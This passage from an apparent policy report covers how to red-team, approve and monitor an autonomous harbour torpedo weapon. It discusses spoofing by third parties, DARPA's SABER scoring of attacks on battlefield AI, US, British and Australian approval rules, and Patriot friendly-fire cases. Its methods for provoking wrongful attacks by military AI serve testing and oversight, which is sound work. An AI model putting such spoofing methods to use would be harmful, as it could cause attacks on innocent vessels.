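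Attackers can also reach a weapon through its networks. The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), in force since February, sets procedures for cyber testing during development. At Plymouth, Walter and colleagues found known security flaws in common software used to build the recognition model, and an update would fix most of them. The workshop where technicians load the harbour weapon's new software may be easier to enter than a container moored under water, so the team should try the workshop first.

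Red teams can easily spend all their time on the model. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that red-teaming of generative AI concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks how models, users and their surroundings interact. An autonomous weapon has fewer users than a chatbot, but the same criticism applies if the red team never visits the base where those users work.

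### The operators and their rules

Suppose the navy follows the earlier advice to arm the weapon only during an alert, so that few harmless ships pass while it can attack. Anyone who can cause an alert can then choose when the weapon is armed. A red team could submit a false report of a submarine, with the knowledge of the base commander's superior, and record who checks the report, how long the checks take and whether the weapon is armed before they finish.

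The written rules need red-teaming too. One order may require the weapon to be disarmed when a distress call comes in, while another allows only the duty commander to disarm it. If the duty commander is asleep, operators can't follow both. The team might also stage a distress call at a change of watch, when the outgoing operator may think the incoming one has dealt with it. Even if everyone involved is competent and well trained, the weapon may still be armed when the lifeboats arrive.

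### A third party who wants an innocent ship hit

Most red teams assume an enemy who wants to get past the weapon or disable it, but a third party, possibly far from the torpedo, might want the weapon to attack the wrong ship. A wrongful attack on a foreign ferry could turn allies against each other, discredit the coastal state or start a war that the third party wants.

This kind of deception has precedents. In June 2021, false identity signals showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, although webcams showed both in port at Odesa. No autonomous weapon was involved, and people could check the webcams.

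The statistics behind the performance threshold become unreliable when someone can provoke a mistake deliberately. Suppose ordinary traffic would cause a certain mistake once in 1,000 years, 50 times less often than the government's limit allows. Someone who learns how to cause the mistake could still do it next week. The navy therefore shouldn't excuse a failure because its trigger is rare in ordinary traffic if a person could arrange that trigger.

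The red team can begin with a discussion among diplomats, intelligence officers, maritime lawyers and ship's captains about who would gain if the weapon sank each kind of vessel in the approach. The group then looks for ways that party could make an innocent ship seem responsible for a hostile act. At sea, the team can stage an imitation launch near a cooperating freighter and check whether the weapon attributes the launch to the freighter. If the source is unclear, the weapon should label the freighter "unknown" and hold fire, even though a real attack may be under way. The team should also check that the weapon's recordings would survive an incident and let outside investigators reconstruct what happened, since the coastal state might have to prove that somebody had tricked the weapon.

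### Repairing more than the example found

Once the team can reproduce a failure, the easiest repair is to add the recordings to the training data, but the model may then learn little beyond those recordings. Suppose the team stages 30 variants of the rescue-boat case, with different ships, boats and distances, and the weapon would have fired in 12. The team gives the developers 10 variants, including 4 failures, and keeps the other 20, which include 8 failures. After retraining, the weapon gets all 10 right but would still fire in 5 of the other 20. If the team had retested only the first 10, the problem would have seemed fixed.

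As with the sealed recordings, the team needs new variants for each further retest. It should also rerun the ordinary recordings to check that retraining hasn't caused new errors.

The team should also look for a common cause. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends regularly reviewing past failures for patterns. If the weapon fails on rescue boats, pilot boats and jet skis, the model may be classifying any small, fast propeller as a torpedo. Fixing the three failures separately would leave that problem in place for other kinds of small craft.

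Sinha and colleagues note that AI systems often contain bugs that engineers can't patch, which changes how a team should disclose and reduce them. When the navy can't fully fix a fault, it can add a rule outside the model, for example that the weapon may not fire for an hour after a distress call. But an attacker could then send a false distress call to stop the weapon from firing, and the base would have to rely on patrol boats during that hour. This risk is probably worth accepting for a weapon whose worst mistake is sinking a ship in distress.

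### What a finding should block

Walter and colleagues rank threats by how easy an attack is, what the attacker gains and what harm it does. For the harbour weapon, the most useful way to grade a finding is by what the navy may not do until somebody has dealt with it. The navy should agree on the grades before the search begins, when nobody yet knows which ones will cause delay.

| Grade | Finding | What it blocks |
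|---|---|---|
| A | The weapon would fire at a harmless vessel that is behaving normally, is in distress or has been set up by a third party | All authority to attack; the weapon may only report |
| B | The weapon would fire at a harmless vessel, but only in a condition that the base can reliably detect, such as a storm | Authority to attack in that condition |
| C | The weapon misses attackers or abstains too often | Any plan that relies on the weapon to stop those attackers |
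| D | The weapon confuses labels that don't lead to an attack | Nothing; engineers correct it in a later update |

Programme staff will be tempted to move findings from A to B, which is justified only if the navy can show that it would detect the condition every time and disarm the weapon soon enough. Heavy rain may qualify, but a ship with a damaged propeller doesn't, because the base usually won't know about the damage.

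A finding still belongs in grade A if it leads to a wrongful attack, even when exploiting it requires inside access. Better locks on the workshop may make such an attack less likely, but the team has to test them before anyone lowers the grade.

### When to stop

If a red team stops because its money has run out, the navy learns little from the stopping date. A rule such as "stop after 30 days without a new grade A finding" is better, but a tired or unimaginative team can easily meet it.

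An independent engineer can test how thorough the red team is by planting ten known faults in a copy of the weapon's software without telling the team. If the team finds eight, it may have found about 80% of the real faults too, provided that the planted ones are as hard to find. Planted faults are often easier to find, because they are limited to those the engineer can think of. Afterwards, the engineer must remove every planted fault and prove that none remain.

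The navy can also use two teams that don't talk to each other. Suppose one finds 12 kinds of fault and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. If they search independently, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. But both teams will tend to find the easy faults, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Four is therefore closer to a minimum, and the search should continue.

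Sometimes it makes sense to stop red-teaming early. If the red team finds in the first week that the weapon can't tell rescue boats from torpedoes, engineers will have to change the design, and more testing would mostly reveal faults in a version the navy will never field.

### SABER and the problem of realism

Critics of red-teaming say that the attacks are unrealistic. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), which announces a programme on the subject by the US defence research agency DARPA, partly supports this criticism. Researchers have demonstrated most attacks on AI in controlled settings, often with direct access to the model and its inputs, which may mislead people about how well the attacks would work in the field. DARPA's programme page for *SABER* states that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely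 unknown".

SABER tries to measure them. Companies develop the tools, existing defence projects supply the vehicles, and a separate government team plans, runs and evaluates the exercises. The team starts without passwords or a copy of the model, but DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the red team will get differing amounts of information about the systems, to show how much access matters. Each of the two nine-month exercises includes four week-long experiments. In one exercise, the team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a goal, and in the other it tries to make drones fail their missions.

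DARPA scores the red team with the formula

1 / (θ_P × *P* + θ_T × *T* + θ_C × *C*).

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, and *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to between 0 and 1. The weights θ set how much each one matters. With equal weights of one third, an attack that halves performance scores 3.3 if *T* and *C* are both 0.2. An attack that reduces performance by a fifth scores the same if *T* and *C* are both 0.05. DARPA wants the score to rise 40% above its starting value by the ninth month of each exercise.

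The formula gives higher scores to attacks within a real enemy's means, which is a good answer to the criticism that red-team attacks are unrealistic. But it is the wrong score for the harbour weapon. If performance means stopping attackers, a trick that makes the weapon ignore every attacker scores very well, while one that makes it sink a single ferry may barely change the score. The navy would have to count wrongful attacks separately and treat any repeatable one as a success for the red team.

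Results are still to come. On 4 May, the American software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract that includes field tests. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems. If the 24-month schedule began in May, the first exercise started around September 2026 and will last until about May 2027. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says that people have focused too much on the model and that the surroundings, sensors, data and communication links can all be vulnerable. His advice would apply equally well to a harbour, although neither exercise takes place under water.

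A realistic exercise can still mislead if the red team imagines the wrong enemy. The Department of Defense guidebook lists this among the limits of adversarial testing. A navy can reduce the risk by replacing some members of the team between rounds and by including people who know the local smugglers and fishermen as well as the rival fleet.

### Giving the team authority

The other common complaint is that commanders ignore red teams. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American war game, a retired Marine general commanding the red side sank much of the US fleet in the simulation. The organisers refloated the ships and later restricted what the red side could do. They had a reason, since thousands of troops were waiting to practise other parts of the plan, but the episode shows how easily organisers can set aside a red team's finding to keep to a schedule.

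Findings sometimes lead to changes, as with the 49 procedures changed for the uncrewed aircraft. That team worked shortly before the flight tests, when the procedures were still easy to change. The harbour weapon's red team should likewise start during bench tests, return for the sea trials and be able to halt a trial on its own authority. If it arrives only after the navy has bought 50 weapons, even a grade A finding will meet strong resistance.

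Red-teaming continues after the navy fields the weapon. The guidebook recommends dedicated red teams for fielded systems, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. Richard and colleagues propose that somebody should take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty when testers of AI agents can't produce enough evidence, and set conditions under which approval expires. A red-team report on the harbour weapon could expire after a year, or sooner if engineers update the software, the base changes its alert rules or a new kind of vessel starts using the port.

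## Who approves fielding, on what evidence, and what is exempt

A red-team finding can prevent the harbour weapon from being fielded only if it reaches someone with the power to reject the weapon. That person usually has not taken part in the trials and must decide from documents.

### The approval file

The approval file should contain the test and red-team reports, a legal review, the proposed operating envelope and a list of open faults, naming who is willing to accept each one. A safety case uses these documents as evidence in a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. British defence projects have relied on safety cases for decades.

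Combining the evidence in one argument can reveal a problem that no single report shows. Suppose the base arms the weapon only during alerts, when 500 harmless vessels pass each year. Seven months of silent recording without a false alarm have ruled out a false alarm rate above 1 in 10,000, so false alarms could still use up the limit of 0.05 wrongful attacks a year. But a torpedo can also hit a bystander after a correct decision to fire. The torpedo team has made 20 range runs without an error, which rule out only error rates above about 14%. With one attacker every two years, the torpedo could add up to 0.07 wrongful attacks a year, which alone exceeds the limit.

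The navy could cut the armed time to 300 harmless passages a year, which would use 0.03 of the limit. It could also make 74 clean runs instead of 20, which would bring the torpedo's share below 0.02. Each claim would then hold at 95% confidence, but the navy could be sure of only 90% confidence in both together.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was already safe. They had also left many hazards unresolved. One remedy is to pay somebody to write a case that the weapon is unsafe. That person might argue, for example, that barnacles will have muffled a hydrophone by the tenth month, and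 the navy would have to answer with measurements.

### The two senior reviews

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets the American approval procedure. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the current one dates from January 2023. Under paragraph 1.2.c, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, which begins once a preliminary design exists, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

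Section 4 lists what they must verify.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators appropriate judgement over the use of force | Trials have demonstrated this, together with the displays, doctrine and training |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
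| Risk to others | The design and the plan for its use account for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises both the chance and the consequences of failure | The safeguards exist, and so does a monitoring regime |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
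| Users | No separate item | Training is adequate, and operators can understand the controls and switch the weapon on and off |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles | The planned use follows them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The list has some odd gaps. Risk to non-targets (ferries and freighters, for the harbour weapon) is a separate item only in the first review, when the reviewers have a design but few test results. They can still raise that risk in the second review, because the tests must suit the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. They must verify that testing has assessed performance, but they don't have to verify that performance reached any stated level. The under secretary who oversees developmental testing also takes part only in the first review, although a working group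 that includes the under secretary's office and the operational test office supports both reviews.

An approval has no expiry date, but under paragraph 4.1.a a weapon needs two new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. The programme therefore has an interest in calling a change minor. Smaller changes still require retesting, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the design or surroundings that require more testing.

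The demand for quick reprogramming is poorly suited to underwater weapons. Sending a 10-megabyte recognition model over an acoustic link of 3 kilobits per second would take more than seven hours, and retraining the model may introduce new errors. A short, reliable order to disarm would improve safety more than reprogramming would.

Paragraph 4.2 lets any of the four officials ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. It sets no time limit on the waiver. The waiver covers only the reviews, so the testing rules in section 3 still apply.

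### What skips the reviews

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior reviews if they have no autonomous mode. It also exempts autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. Operator-supervised weapons that attack "materiel" are exempt when they defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, or when they provide local defence of bases and crewed platforms against attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers.

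That last exemption is reasonable for a weapon like the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which has fired automatically at incoming missiles since 1980. A sailor can stop the gun, and the missiles have nobody on board. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. Officials are supposed to document why the exemption applies, and commanders need approval to use the weapon in other ways.

Mines have a much broader exemption, because paragraph 1.1.b excludes them from the whole directive, including its testing rules. The directive does not define a mine. Other American rules still require a legal review of mines, and a navy may test them thoroughly for its own reasons. The harbour weapon could therefore face very different procedures depending on whether it is called a mine and on its communications.

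| Version of the harbour weapon | Likely treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| The navy classifies it as a mine | Outside the directive |
| It is not a mine and has no reliable link to the base | Both senior reviews |
| It has a cable, and an officer can stop an attack in time | Probably no senior review, but testing and a legal review |
| It reports contacts and an officer selects every target | No senior review if it has no autonomous mode |
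| It has no torpedo and only records | Outside the directive |

It is unclear whether the exemption covers the version with a cable. A submarine arguably counts as materiel even with a crew on board, but that reading fits poorly with the rule's purpose of singling out weapons that might kill people by mistake. The exemption also depends on real supervision. With a cable, most of the delay is the officer's 20 seconds of thinking, during which the torpedo runs about 310 metres. An abort order would still come soon enough for a target 3 km away if the torpedo can receive it, but the navy should have to show the results of its abort trials before it claims the exemption.

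A navy also can't avoid review by fielding a weapon in a report-only mode and enabling its autonomous mode later. The directive covers weapons with both modes, so such a weapon would probably need both reviews from the start.

### Washington in 2026

The White House memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide. The yearly review that the White House ordered covers the directive, not individual weapons. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, and plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

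The revision could also change what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or munition. This would matter in the harbour if the navy put the recognition model on a computer ashore and the torpedoes in a separate launcher, because the programme might otherwise describe the computer as an information system and the launcher as equipment that only executes commands.

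The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill proposed by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would put the review process into law. It would make the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for both reviews, in consultation with the Vice Chairman before fielding. The policy under secretary would lose the power to refuse a weapon. The first review would come before prototyping, earlier than under the directive, and each approval would last three years. The operational test office would have to ensure that every covered system works as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, whichever purchasing route the programme took.

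But the bill's exceptions are wider than the directive's. It too leaves out mines, and it exempts operator-supervised weapons that select and engage materiel targets to intercept urgent or massed attacks, without limiting them to local defence of bases and crewed platforms as the directive does. The bill's testing section applies only to systems covered by its general policy, so an exempt weapon would escape both the review and the new legal duty to test. The directive's testing rules would still apply to that weapon, but only for as long as the Pentagon kept them.

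One exception, for weapons that no operator monitors continuously, seems to suit the harbour weapon in deep water. The defence secretary would first have to complete a review and find the weapon safer and more reliable than approved alternatives with continuous supervision. The secretary would then notify the congressional defence committees, and any of them could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. The law would therefore require a comparison with the patrol boat, which is an improvement.

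The Senate Armed Services Committee put text that largely follows the bill into its version of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the result as a framework that emphasises human responsibility while largely endorsing autonomous weapons. The text would require fail-safe mechanisms and records of how a system selected its targets. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that incident reports would go to a central repository and would include near misses, so testers could also learn from cases where a weapon almost fired. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill on design and safety requirements, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*.

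None of this is law yet. Negotiators were still working on the final defence bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. If they drop the text, it will have another chance. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) says Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee from January. Coons may move to the Foreign Relations Committee.

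Fewer people are left to do the checking. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its staff by about half, to 46. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports, in the same year that senators proposed giving it more to do. The division that helps teach programmes about responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February, while the Pentagon had more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ. Six of the ten officials in the watchdog's survey said that their teams had identified risks in using their projects on operations. That is a good sign, but somebody independent still has to judge whether the projects have dealt with those risks.

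The Pentagon is building an organisation to field autonomous systems faster. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027, with a nominee for commander due by 7 January. If Congress does not pass the legislation, the planners expect Hegseth to delegate whatever powers he already has. The Senate Armed Services Committee would permit a similar command, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* calls its prospects in the final bill doubtful.

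The most important detail for testing is who reports to whom. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists one task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. The Senate's proposed command would also have its own operational test authority. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 partly because the services had been evaluating weapons they wanted to buy. A task force that has to deploy weapons by a deadline would also be tempted to judge them leniently. Its tests may be excellent, and frontline users often notice things that engineers miss, but an outside office should be able to see the raw results and publish a disagreement.

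The joint targeting doctrine revised in April does not change the approval procedure, because paragraph 2.10.c of the directive requires joint doctrine to comply with the directive. But the revised doctrine accepts that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, and programme offices will notice that their leaders are leaning towards such systems.

### Britain and Australia

In Britain, the rules that apply depend first on whether a system uses AI. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and projects with more serious ethical risks need approval from more senior people, up to ministers. JSP 936 covers AI across defence, so it should cover the harbour weapon's recognition model even if the weapon is called a mine. An older mine with fixed logic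 and no AI might fall outside it, even if that mine were more likely to hit a ferry.

British policy since 2022 also rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". People can provide that involvement by supervising the weapon live or by setting the limits within which it operates. The harbour weapon might therefore be acceptable without a working link if its limits were narrow enough, which makes the evidence for those limits especially important.

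At the Geneva talks in 2019, Australia described its approach as a system of control with several layers. Legal and policy limits come first, followed by design, testing, training, orders for the particular mission and review afterwards. A later layer can catch what an earlier one missed. For example, a commander who knows that nobody tested the weapon in rough winter seas can order the base to disarm it before a storm. But the same mistake can affect several layers. If the answer key for the tests labels every submerged submarine as hostile, the test report, the training course and the commander's orders will probably all repeat the error.

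Of the three approaches, the American directive specifies most clearly who must sign and what they must check, but it has the largest gap in its coverage of mines. Britain's rules close much of that gap but leave more to the judgement of the people who grade the risk. The harbour weapon would be safest under rules that combined Britain's broader coverage, the American sign-off requirements and Australia's attention to the particular mission.

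### Article 36 and the Geneva text

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions binds Britain and Australia. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own rules.

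The duty covers any rule of international law that applies to the state, so a review of the harbour weapon should consider innocent passage as well as the law of war. Besides a description of the hardware, the lawyers need the twelve counts from the four-label specification, the conditions of the trials and the red team's findings, because a weapon that is lawful in a closed military area may be unlawful in a busy shipping lane. Article 36 does not specify an error rate or a testing method, and it does not require a state to publish the review. Only a minority of states are known to conduct such reviews systematically.

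International talks have added little to this so far. In 2019, states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed principles under which risk assessment should be part of design, development, testing and deployment. On 4 September 2026, their expert group agreed on a fuller text about what autonomous weapons are and what limits should apply to them. In late October, Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reported that the text was still unpublished.

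It is unclear what the agreed text still requires on testing. The requirement that autonomous weapons work predictably and safely was deleted, and without it a testing clause could oblige a state to run trials without specifying what they must show. A navy could then find in trials that the harbour weapon fires on 1 freighter in 1,000, and still comply.

The two-year mandate of 21 November commits nobody to binding rules, so a government that wants to moor the harbour weapon in 2027 will have to rely on its own standard. It could voluntarily adopt the deleted requirement and publish its definition of "predictably", such as a maximum rate of wrongful attacks in named waters.

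### The argument for speed

Many officers would object that this much testing takes too long. They would argue that a rival that fields imperfect weapons early can learn from using them, and that by the time a cautious navy has perfected its own weapon, the threat it was designed for will have changed. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the work on the new American command, wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems to expand, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports. They also insisted that nobody would declare a system ready on paper.

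Paperwork is a poor substitute for use in combat, but combat mainly shows whether a weapon hits what its users want it to hit. Hindustan Times describes an acceptance test that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September. Each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The test is quick, realistic and easy to fail, and it suits a drone whose target a person has chosen. For a weapon that chooses its own targets, the test would also need to include vehicles it should not hit, such as an ambulance and a tractor.

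Delay leaves the harbour exposed to attack, but that risk can be compared with the risk of arming the weapon too early. An average of 0.3 attackers will come during the 219 days of silent recording. If the navy skips the recording and the weapon's false alarm rate turns out to be 1 in 1,000, it will attack about 30 harmless ships over the same period. Even if the port came under attack once a month, waiting would leave it exposed to only about seven attacks. Closing the lane changes the comparison far more than a higher attack rate does. With only 300 harmless passages in the 219 days, the same weapon would make an average of 0.3 wrongful attacks. A government at war therefore has a reasonable case for arming an immature weapon in a closed lane, but a poor one for arming it among ordinary traffic.

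Hegseth's September memo on drone defences contains some useful ideas for speeding up approval. According to ExecutiveGov, it requires officials to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and they must use one another's test results. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. The Pentagon later issued a corrected version of the memo (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026), so some details may have changed.

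Much of this would work for the harbour weapon. Ten days is enough for a lawyer with a complete file, and nobody gains from repeating a well-run bench test. Sharing results is riskier when the surroundings differ. A clean record in one port is weak evidence of how the weapon will perform in another with more dredgers and a different seabed, so the second port should reuse the bench tests and do its own silent recording. Hasty tests can also cause delays, as the US Navy found in 2025 when a collision between drone boats led the Pentagon to pause a contract indefinitely.

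### Monitoring and reapproval

An interim approval is safe only if somebody can withdraw it. With the harbour weapon, it is fairly easy to tell when to withdraw approval, because silent recording can continue all year even if the base arms the weapon for only two or three days.

Suppose the navy approved the weapon after about 30,000 clean passages, on the claim that it would wrongly fire on fewer than 1 ship in 10,000. After another year of listening with the same software, it will have about 80,000 passages. The navy could then still make that claim at 95% confidence with three logged mistakes in total, but not with four. At the fourth mistake, the approval should lapse automatically. After each mistake, the navy should also suspend the weapon's authority to attack until engineers understand what went wrong. If the approval states the four-mistake limit in advance, a commander won't have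 to argue about it during a crisis.

The Coons-Reed bill's three-year limit would be a useful backstop, but a date alone is not enough. If a shipping company introduced a new type of ferry a month after the approval, the approval would still run for another 35 months. It should also end when engineers change the software, when traffic moves outside the tested mix, when the red team makes a grade A finding or when the base can no longer identify passing ships. The directive's monitoring regime could supply these triggers, if programmes have the staff to run it.

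### What one state can show another

The states whose ships pass the harbour have the most reason to see the approval file, but the coastal state has good reasons to withhold most of it. The recordings would reveal which submarines the weapon can recognise, and the score at which the weapon attacks might help a rival work out how quiet its submarines need to be.

The least a government can disclose about a review is that it took place and who signed it, and some governments do not always disclose even that. DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through, or would go through, the review under Directive 3000.09. Secrecy about a weapon's performance is understandable, but it is harder to see what an enemy would learn from knowing that three officials had approved a weapon that was already public knowledge.

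Results for harmless ships are also less sensitive than results for submarines. A navy could announce that its weapon had never wrongly decided to fire in 30,000 identified passages, including 60 by dredgers, without revealing how well it detects an attacker. If the weapon did make mistakes, the navy should publish how many but withhold the exact sounds that caused them, because a third party could use those sounds to make the weapon fire on an innocent ship.

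A neighbour might reasonably distrust the coastal state's own figures. The neighbour could send its own trawlers and ferries through the approach while the weapon listened without a torpedo and neutral observers read the log. After 299 crossings without an error, it could rule out an error rate of 1 in 100 or higher for ships like those, at 95% confidence. The harbour limit is far stricter than that, but because the neighbour would have chosen the ships, the developer could not have tuned the weapon to them in advance.

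It is much harder to prove that the weapon in the water runs the software that passed the tests. One partial solution is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file that in practice changes if anyone alters the file. The navy could deposit the hash of the approved software with a neutral body without revealing the software. After an incident, inspectors could calculate the hash of the software in the weapon and compare it with the deposited one. This works only if the state lets them open the weapon and they can trust the copy they read from it.

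Investigators have so far depended on luck. In July 2026 a Russian drone with no radio link killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Hindustan Times reports that specialists could read what the drone's developers had trained it to attack because its computer was not encrypted. A state more careful with its secrets would leave much less evidence. The harbour weapon could instead keep an encrypted record of its sensor data and decisions on the base's side of the cable. The navy and the neutral body would each hold one key, and opening the record would require both.

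## What earlier misidentifications show about testing

This testing is worth doing only if it finds the kinds of fault that lead to wrongful attacks. No public inquiry covers a weapon quite like the one in the harbour, but several cover highly automated weapons whose crews had only seconds or minutes to overrule them. For some of these weapons, there is also evidence of what earlier tests had found.

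Investigators know the outcome, so earlier warnings look more obvious to them than they did to people at the time. One safeguard is to give an engineer only the documents that existed the day before the accident and ask for a test plan. If a document already describes the fault, people knew about it. If none does, but a competent plan would have included the conditions that caused it, a feasible test would have found it. If no reasonable plan would have included those conditions, the fault is visible only in hindsight.

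### The Tornado that met the criteria for a missile

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army used it against ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

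On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery's radar was tracking an object that did not answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

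The Tornado's IFF system had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery might still have identified the aircraft through an older, unencrypted mode, but it didn't have the codes, perhaps because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and how its crew used it.

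A missing reply is weak evidence of an attack when most aircraft are friendly. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of fighting, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If a fault silenced 1 in 50 of those flights, there would be 820 silent friendly flights, about 90 for every missile. The rest of the evidence had to come from the flight path, and the criteria were so broad that an aircraft could easily match them.

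Both weaknesses had appeared in earlier exercises and tests. The board found that encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon test director, says in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests had revealed communications problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s. The engineering psychologist John Hawley writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that a series of operational tests had also shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and training did not cover it. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, cites evidence that the tests had revealed the risk of mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation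 missile, the mistake that killed the Tornado's crew.

The Army had assumed that operators would correct for misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that nobody had tested this. A trial could have done so by showing crews a mix of real threats and mislabeled friendly aircraft, and counting how many of the wrong labels they caught.

Testing Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles would have cost even less. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, so testers could have recorded ordinary landings, removed the IFF replies and run the tracks through Patriot's software. If 1 landing in 20 met the criteria for a missile, 59 independent recordings would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one such landing.

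It is less clear whether a rule to wait would have saved the aircraft. The British board thought that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, and that the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley says the crew had less than 10 seconds. If the British figure is right, the crew had time to wait 10 seconds for a second classification, but if Hawley's is right, waiting might have been fatal had the missile been real. Testers could settle this in advance by logging how long each wrong label lasts and how much time a real missile would leave the crew to decide.

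### An order to get ready

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

About ten days later, on 2 April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives the most detailed account. Electromagnetic interference had produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But Patriot was in automatic mode with a threat on its screen, so the order made the first available launcher fire. As the interceptor neared the missile's expected position, its seeker began to search and found the F/A-18.

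Central Command's summary, relayed in a news report in the AI Incident Database, says instead that the battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile and that the headquarters then wrongly designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Hawley worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and studied these accidents for the Army, but parts of his account may be inference.

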